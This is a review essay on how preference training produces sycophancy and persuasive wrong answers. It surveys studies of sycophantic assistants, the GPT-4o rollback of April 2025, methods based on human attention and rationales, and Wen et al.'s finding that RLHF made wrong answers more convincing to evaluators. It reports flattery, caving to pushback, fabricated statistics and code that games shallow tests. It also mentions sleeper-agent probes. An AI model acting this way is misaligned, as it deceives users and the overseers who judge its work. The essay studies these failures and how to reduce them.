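Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them rather than tell them the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five chat assistants tested. Anthropic's Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

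The developers of all five assistants had used human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it hadn't been trained on, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

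Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a win more likely. With everything else equal, no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, had mixed results. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised or criticised a text according to whether the user claimed to like it. It also repeated users' mistakes more often, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an older model, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes less often.

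Even in that second test, the reward model chose less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation it was scoring, so it could have done better. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. But reinforcement learning with this reward did not train it out, and as Sharma and colleagues argue, a reward that strongly penalised sycophancy should have done so.

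"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested how often judges prefer persuasive wrong answers to correct ones. For each of 266 misconceptions, thousands of replies were generated that agreed with a user who believed it, and the one that a reward model scored highest was kept. The Claude 2 reward model scored these replies above a short, plain correction 95% of the time. It usually gave higher scores to corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the wrong answer 45% of the time.

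Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had not voiced the false beliefs themselves, so their mistakes came from difficulty telling which answer was true rather than from flattery.

The researchers then generated 4,096 responses to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were sycophantic. If a perfect judge had chosen from the same responses, about 25% would have been sycophantic.

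### How a small bias grows

The formula for the optimal policy shows how training can enlarge a bias of a few percentage points. Suppose a model gives a confident wrong answer to a certain question 30% of the time and a hedged right one 70% of the time. Judges pick the confident wrong answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward advantage is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or 0.20.

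If the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 30:70 to about 3.2:1, which takes the wrong answer's share from 30% to about 76%. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The table gives results for other levels of bias and for β = 0.05, the 2020 project's main setting.

| How often judges pick the wrong answer | Its share after training, β = 0.1 | Its share after training, β = 0.05 |
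|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 49% | 68% |
| 55% | 76% | 96% |
| 60% | 96% | over 99% |

Training amplifies good judgement in the same way. If judges pick the right answer 55% of the time, the trained model almost never gives the wrong one. Whether preference training makes a model more or less truthful therefore depends on which answer judges favour, even narrowly, on each kind of question.

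Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this mechanism into a general result. For any behaviour that an output either shows or doesn't show, the change in its share at the optimum is:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here p is the behaviour's share before training, m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over outputs that show the behaviour, m₀ is the same average over outputs that don't, and Z is the average over all outputs. If we set the hedged answer's reward to 0 in the example, then m₁ = 7.4, m₀ = 1 and Z ≈ 2.9, so the change is 0.21 × 6.4/2.9, or 46 percentage points.

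Because of the factor p(1 − p), a model that almost always gives the right answer shifts less toward the wrong one. If the wrong answer had started at 1%, its share would have reached only about 7%. When optimisation is weak, the behaviour spreads if outputs that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. When optimisation is strong, a few outputs with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average.

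Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the judges. The gap depends on the average log-odds with which judges prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, not on how many comparisons the agreeing answers win. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The log-odds from the first nine pairs add up to 1.8 and the tenth subtracts 2.9, so on average the reward still favours correction.

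To test whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher, they wrote prompts in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Selecting the best of N responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

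They conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. That rater may believe the mistake in the prompt, and will then prefer the answer that repeats it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat assistant come from those people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added these ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

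OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to the company's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of each change. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

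OpenAI's checks before launch didn't stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results. In effect, it relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, which is close to what Ziegler and colleagues called perilous in 2019.

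By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before each launch, block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How much preference training adds

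If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should be much more sycophantic just after it than just before. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, and how often it was too accommodating when giving personal advice. The table shows the percentages before and after preference training.

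| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Over-accommodating advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions. It came after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check. This increase is the best evidence against blaming human preferences for most of the sycophancy.

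This result doesn't entirely rule out judges as a source of the bias. Much of the supervised training data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so it may carry a bias those models learned from judges. All three developers also used DPO or a variant of it, and the results may differ for reinforcement learning against a reward model. Yang and colleagues also located a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model, and the chosen responses in the preference data activated it more than the rejected ones did.

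Researchers also disagree partly because they count different behaviours as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. These models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, but every version with further training gave up its answers more often. That further training included supervised fine-tuning, so preference feedback may not be the cause.

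Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma's team had analysed, the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of pairs, and less in 24.9%. The gap was often largest where the user was right. They conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that judges generally prefer responses that flatter users.

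A critic could answer that weak support is enough. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time, and strong optimisation can turn a majority of that size into a model that produces the agreeable response almost every time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may also learn to favour agreement in general, even if judges mostly rewarded it where it was deserved. So far, though, Yang and colleagues have measured much smaller increases than the formula would allow.

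### Changing the judges

Supporters of preference feedback reply that the judging can be improved. The 2020 project had already changed its labellers' behaviour by training them and paying them hourly, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators and combining their votes more carefully.

A comparison of datasets by Bhattacharjee's team gives this reply some support. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for whichever answer they like. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable response had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. The datasets differed in their instructions, annotators and conversations, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

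Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested changes to the judging process in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game, where each move lost a point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. A learning algorithm has to assume how people choose between routes. People might compare the points collected on each route, or how close each route came to the best possible decisions. These rules can lead to different choices, because a route that picks up a coin can collect more points than one that heads for the goal, even if heading for the goal was the better decision. If people use one rule and the algorithm assumes the other, it can learn the wrong reward.

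The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's choices into line with a chosen rule:

- Showing participants the calculated quantities for each route brought their choices close to either rule. In practice this is rarely possible, because calculating the quantities requires the very reward that developers are trying to learn.
- Training participants to follow a rule worked about as well in the same game. When participants had to apply their training to a new one, their choices no longer conformed to one of the rules, perhaps because the process was too tiring.
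- Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules in some settings.

These results show that developers can influence how people turn their goals into choices. They don't show that training people helps them notice false statements, because participants compared moves in a game, not claims in a text. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that most language models are trained on judgements of single responses, where the difference between these rules largely disappears. Even a judge who follows the intended rule perfectly can miss a persuasive error if, like Sharma's crowdworkers, they lack the knowledge to spot it.

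Developers can also correct the reward after collecting the judgements. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from making a model more sycophantic. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.20, which exactly cancels the wrong answer's advantage. To apply it, developers need a reliable detector for responses that endorse false beliefs, and a strongly optimised policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

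Replacing human judges with a language model can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on the scores of such a judge, using instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. This model inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. With randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others.

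## The case for recording where people look

Even with better judges, developers would learn only which response each judge preferred. If two summaries of a post differ in length, tone and one date, the choice doesn't show which difference mattered, and a reward model that relies on length may predict the choice as well as one that checks the date. Supporters of human attention signals therefore want to also record where judges look or which words they highlight, which would at least narrow down the reason.

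### How much a choice reveals

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If each output is equally likely to be the better one and a judge picks correctly 73% of the time, the choice provides about 0.16 bits about which is better. The 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 summarisation project therefore carry at most about 8 kilobytes of information.

Small amounts of information can add up, though. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) tested demonstrations and comparisons as ways of teaching an algorithm what a person wants in simple grid worlds. Demonstrations were very informative at first but soon added little. Comparisons were less efficient but eventually provided more information.

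A more serious difficulty is that judges don't notice everything. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(h + a\,\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that a judge would see after studying both outputs fully. The multiplier a measures how much of that difference the judge notices with the attention they actually give, and h covers habits unrelated to quality, such as favouring a familiar format. If h is zero, an even split between judges can mean that two summaries are equally good (Δ is near 0), or that one contains a serious error that hardly anyone notices (a is near 0). Collecting more labels improves the estimate of h + aΔ but can't separate h, a and Δ.

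Developers also need more labels when attention is low. Suppose h is 0 and the outputs differ by one point. According to Xing's lower bound, developers need at least 4 labels when a is 1, and at least 325 when a is 0.1, to identify the better output with at most a 5% chance of error.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example based on Xing's, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A, so judges pick B over C 73% of the time but A over C only 55% of the time. They also pick A over B 55% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. Yet if developers compare each pair equally often and fit a reward model to the choices, B scores highest at about 0.63, followed by A at about 0.52 and C at 0, because judges pick B over C so often.

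Measuring how people judge could help separate small differences from hidden ones. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the gap's size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest gaps.

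The gaze data from this experiment are harder to use. For a given gap, the odds of choosing a bar were about 2.5 times higher for each extra second people spent looking at it rather than the other. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were about to choose. Either way, gaze helped predict the choice but wasn't evidence that the chosen bar was closer. Judging angles is also very different from comparing two answers, and the analysis covered which option people looked at, not which part of it.

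### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A reward model can predict choices from a feature that is merely correlated with quality, as the 2020 reward models partly did with length. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy choices and missing information about the situation can all make this problem worse. Policies trained on the resulting rewards moved into unfamiliar situations, where they scored well on the learned reward but badly on the true one.

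Some recent judge models write out their reasons before choosing, so researchers can compare those reasons with people's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a dataset of experts' explanations for their preferences, split each explanation into separate points, and measured how many of those points each of 19 language models also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower.

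In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Both models preferred the same response as the expert. The expert rejected the other response because it left out the product's name and broke the limit. The smaller model cited the winner's layout and emoji, and matched none of the expert's four points. Even the best models in the study matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons.

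Wang and colleagues then trained a judge model on reasons as well as choices. It earned a reward only if it chose correctly, and the reward was larger the better its reasons matched the expert's. On two benchmarks for judge models, it beat a model trained on choices alone by 3 and 7 percentage points. The reasons a model states aren't necessarily the ones it used, and a valid point earned no credit if the expert had left it out. Still, the gain suggests that the experts' reasons contained useful information that their choices didn't.

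*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also found that models often made the right choice while giving a flawed critique, whereas correct answers in mathematics rarely came with faulty working. A likely reason is that a model guessing between two options will be right half the time but can almost never guess a numerical answer.

An earlier proposal was to ask people why they preferred one option. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people compared two ways of driving a simulated car and said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, mattered most. The choice provides one bit of information, and naming one of seven features can provide up to 2.8 more. With this extra information, the algorithm learned the intended reward faster in simulations, and people in a follow-up study preferred the resulting driving.

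This works only if developers can list the relevant features in advance. Nobody has a complete list for summaries or photographs, but a person can still point to a word or part of an image.

### Penalising reliance on the wrong part

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, showed how training can use that kind of information. They start from the input gradient, which measures how much a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An annotator supplies a mask A for each example, with 1 for every part that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises this loss:

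$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The index n runs over examples, d over parts of the input (such as pixels) and k over possible answers. The model gives answer k the probability ŷ, while y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ. The "right reasons" term discourages the model from using the masked parts, but it doesn't require large gradients elsewhere, because nobody knows in advance how large a useful gradient should be.

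The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits with a decoy, a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers masked the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on normal digits.

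Masking parts of a few training images can change which rule a network learns. In a toy task with two equally good rules, networks consistently learned the same one. Masking that rule's inputs in about 5% of the images made them learn the other. Masking 50 images, or 0.2%, was enough if every training batch included some masked images.

These experiments were easy cases because the researchers had planted the decoys and knew exactly where they were. They also recovered normal accuracy on the digits without any annotation. They trained one network, masked whatever it had relied on most, and trained another. This method reduces the need for human masks, though an expert may still have to decide which of the resulting networks to trust.

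A mask also doesn't indicate whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction. Ross and colleagues describe an earlier model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. Masking asthma would stop the model from using it to lower the predicted risk, but would not teach the model that asthma raises the risk.

### Marking the faulty sentence

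People can also mark the model's output. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on a model's answers to questions about supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three groups of errors.

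Suppose a language model writes a false sentence, that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, and then a true one, that water boils at a lower temperature there. The factuality model of Wu and colleagues subtracts 0.5 after the first sentence and adds 0.5 after the second, whereas a single score at the end of the answer would not distinguish between them.

Annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 83% of the time on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers in pairs. The reward model for completeness matched people's judgements on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for a model of overall preference.

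Policies trained on the detailed feedback made fewer errors of each kind than policies trained on preferences. But the workers who supplied the training feedback also checked the results, using the same error categories, which gave the detailed method an advantage. When they compared overall quality on 200 questions, the detailed method won 61 times, lost 49 and tied 90, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

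A second experiment tests more cleanly whether knowing the location of a fault helps. The researchers trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity detector either once per output or after every sentence. The average worst score among four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end, and to 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. Since the detector was the same, the further drop came mainly from knowing which sentence was at fault. The researchers also used that detector to measure the results, and did not check how much people would notice the difference.

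A policy can still exploit whatever detailed rewards leave out. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, answers became about 75% longer and copied heavily from the passages. Marking a sentence as false is more explicit than looking at it, since a reader may linger on a sentence because it is wrong, important or hard to read.

### The ClickMe game

*Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest early test of training on human attention maps. The maps came from an online game called ClickMe, which used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training image classifiers. A player saw a photograph with the name of its category and painted over the parts that best identified the object. Meanwhile, a neural network that received only the painted parts tried to recognise it. Each round ended when the network succeeded or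 after seven seconds, and players earned more points for finishing early.

The game attracted 1,235 players, who produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. At seven seconds a round, they played for at most about 920 hours in total, whereas the 2020 summarisation data took thousands of hours of paid work.

Two players' maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different images. The 200 most frequent players did no better in the second half of their games than in the first, so they had apparently not learned to mark what worked on the network instead of what people find useful.

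The researchers also checked that the painted parts mattered to people. They flashed partly hidden pictures to 120 participants, who had to decide quickly whether each showed an animal. Participants reached their best accuracy when they could see the 6% of pixels ranked most important in the ClickMe maps. Another group saw pictures revealed using maps of where people look when they have no task, and needed the whole image to do as well. Marks that people make for a particular task can evidently be much more useful than records of where they look without one.

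### Matching the network's map to the human one

Linsley and colleagues added an attention module to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. At six of the network's layers, the module calculates weights for different positions and features and multiplies the network's activity by them. During training, an auxiliary loss pulls these weights towards the human map:

$$L_T = L_C + \lambda\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{R^l}{\|R^l\|} - \frac{A^l}{\|A^l\|}\right\|$$

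L_C is the ordinary classification loss. Rˡ is the human map, resized to fit layer l, and Aˡ is the module's map at that layer, reduced to one number per position. Dividing each map by its overall magnitude leaves only the pattern. The distance is 0 when the patterns match and about 1.4 when they don't overlap.

The researchers tried a range of values for the weight λ and chose 6, which improved both classification and the match with human maps. At that weight, a complete mismatch at all six layers would add about 51 to the loss, while guessing evenly among the 1,000 categories would add 6.9. The best weight depends on the training setup, and the researchers used 0.00001 for later runs on different hardware.

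The table shows how the networks did on test images from the ClickMe collection. Top-1 error is how often a network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is how often none of its first five guesses is right.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Human map variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 40.7% | 44% |
| ResNet-50 with human maps | 61.3% | 41.4% | 31% |
| With attention module | 53.9% | 31.0% | 64% |
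| With attention module and boxes | 58.1% | 35.2% | 76% |
| With attention module and human maps | 49.3% | 27.7% | 89% |

The last column is a ratio of correlations. A score of 100% means a network's map resembles a player's map as closely as another player's does. Maps of two different images would score about 31%, so that is roughly the level to expect by chance.

Adding the human maps to the network with the attention module reduced its top-1 error from 53.9% to 49.3% and raised the explained variability from 64% to 89%. The network had the same design in both cases, so the improvement didn't come from the module alone.

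In one control, the researchers replaced each human map with a rectangle around the painted area. This made the network's attention more like people's than training without any human signal did, but top-1 error rose to 58.1%. The detail inside the maps therefore mattered, and more human-like attention did not guarantee better classification.

The other control applied the maps directly to the activity of a ResNet-50 without the attention module. Top-1 error fell by 2.4 percentage points, but top-5 error rose slightly and the resemblance to human maps dropped to about chance. Linsley and colleagues concluded that the maps didn't help this network. Human maps may help little unless the network has a suitable place to apply them.

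The error rates in the table are high because these networks learned from only about 300,000 examples. When the researchers trained on the full set of nearly 1.3 million images, with human maps for about 15% of them, the maps reduced top-1 error from 27.3% to 26.2%. The benefit was smaller with more data, but a smaller share of the images had maps, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Rectangles made almost no difference on the full set.

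The effect on the network's attention carried over to photographs from another collection. On 2,055 pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers measured how well the network's most heavily weighted areas overlapped with the outlines of the objects. They divided the shared area by the total area that either covered, so a perfect match would score 1. Training with human maps raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.26. Even a good map was unlikely to score 1, since players tended to mark faces and wheels instead of whole animals and cars.

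That test measured where the network's attention fell on new photographs, but not whether it classified them correctly. Linsley and colleagues also did not test robustness by altering images, such as by changing the background or adding noise. They counted a network as more interpretable when its attention resembled human maps or fell on the object, which leaves open whether people could understand or predict its decisions better.

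## Does preference feedback make answers more correct?

Supporters and critics of preference feedback agree that it makes people like a model's answers more, but not on whether it makes the answers correct more often. To test this, researchers need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on hurried judges' approval, and few studies of preference training have had one.

### InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers contractors had written, then trained it with PPO against a reward model trained on contractors' preferences. They called the result InstructGPT.

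Two of OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT bear on correctness. The first used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that each invite a common misconception. Human raters judged InstructGPT's answers both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. The second used tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. OpenAI's contractors found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

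These are human judgements, like the accuracy ratings in the summarisation project, but a contractor who has the short source text can usually tell whether a summary contains information that isn't in it.

The comparison with GPT-3, though, combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. OpenAI also published results for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. On TruthfulQA, that model did no better than GPT-3, so InstructGPT's improvement probably came from preference training. On tasks with a source text, however, the supervised model invented information less often than the finished InstructGPT, so preference training seems to have made that problem worse.

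### More approval, but no more right answers

Wen and colleagues could check answers to their reading and programming tasks without relying on their evaluators. They measured how often a model was right before and after PPO, and how often evaluators with little time thought it was right.

For the reading task, the researchers cut each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose an option and wrote an argument for it. They trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on 38,716 general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they used DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, and rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

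The evaluators were fairly skilled. The 35 who judged the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, and could consult the passage during their three minutes. The researchers had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in training, especially any who simply agreed with the model. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

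Approval rose in all three experiments, which used 250 questions per task, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table shows the evaluators' mistakes before and after PPO. A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepts as correct.

| Experiment | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
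| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The researchers calculated false positives only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the two versions failing on different questions. Evaluators didn't put in less effort after the model was trained, either. They used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). In the three experiments, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained. The programming result is the least certain, because it comes from ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

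The reading evaluators started with 41–43% wrong verdicts, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so they couldn't check most of it in three minutes and had to rely heavily on the argument. The experiment is therefore most relevant to people judging material they don't have time to read.

### How wrong answers became convincing

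Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to see how training had changed the model's arguments. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but before training this evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which showed evaluators that its argument was unreliable. After training, it argued more consistently for its choice, whether or not that choice was correct.

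After training, the model's wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote themselves. The model never saw these tests in training, but they were simple, like the two tests that determined its reward. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The evaluator quickly found the mistake in the first program but accepted the second, which passed every test they tried.

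The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead, and the trained model's programs did well in those tests. Evaluators also tended to look first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those.

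The researchers then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. That probe scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. On wrong programs from Wen's model, the probe did little better than guessing, even after the researchers tried many settings.

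The probe may have failed because there was nothing for it to find. A sleeper agent has learned two ways of writing code and switches between them, whereas Wen's model may simply have learned to write programs that pass easy tests, with no internal difference between correct and incorrect ones. The paper's title describes models as learning to "mislead" people, but its evidence concerns the effect on evaluators, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

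### A reward model that couldn't see the passage

The reading experiments have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the study's code and found that the reward model was never given the passage. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The original paper's list of training data also doesn't include the passage among the reward model's inputs. Without the passage, a reward model can learn what a good argument sounds like but has almost no way to tell whether the answer is right.

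The policy received little more, because the code cut each passage to at most 482 tokens during PPO, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The starting model was also biased toward option B, which it chose 88.5% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time. If the right answers are evenly divided between A and B, a model that always gives the same letter will be right half the time, even if its arguments become more persuasive.

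The formula from Shapira and colleagues predicts this result when right and wrong answers receive equally high rewards. If the reward model had favoured the right answer in just 52% of comparisons, a model that started out right half the time would have been right 69% of the time at the optimum, with a KL penalty weight of 0.1. Hiding the passage removes the information that could have produced that advantage.

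According to the critics, Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real judges can't check a long text in the time they have. This is reasonable to model, but the paper doesn't mention it and presents the setup as standard. A hurried judge can also look up one or two claims in the passage, as the study's own evaluators could, but this reward model couldn't look up any.

To see whether the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used general preferences. They first ran it roughly as published, and again reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters because it could take in longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and prompted the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct. This time reward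 and correctness both rose, correctness from 49% to 72%.

This evidence favours preference feedback, with some qualifications. The reward model had learned from human preferences, but its new prompt directed it towards correctness. Also, 49% is a low starting point for a model that was given the whole story. The critics attribute this to limited supervised fine-tuning, so PPO may have taught the model things that better supervised training would already have taught it.

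The critics also tested the new model and prompts with the passage withheld again. Correctness stayed close to chance, which shows how much the passage mattered. But correctness no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts. The critics had limited computing power and didn't test which. Their results also can't separate the effect of showing the passage to the policy from the effect of showing it to the reward model.

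They didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, training could have made its wrong answers more persuasive. So the original finding about false positives stands for the models Wen's team trained, but nobody has measured whether it holds when the reward model can check answers against the source.

The programming experiment has milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which could also explain why the programs became harder to read. The critics didn't repeat this training. The reward was a substitute for what hurried people would check, not a learned preference. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can exploit a shallow check in a way that also works on people who make similar checks, but not how often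 a reward model trained on programmers' preferences would be as shallow.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products that trained models on their users' feedback. But they think Wen's study provides little evidence about how often it happens with hired annotators.

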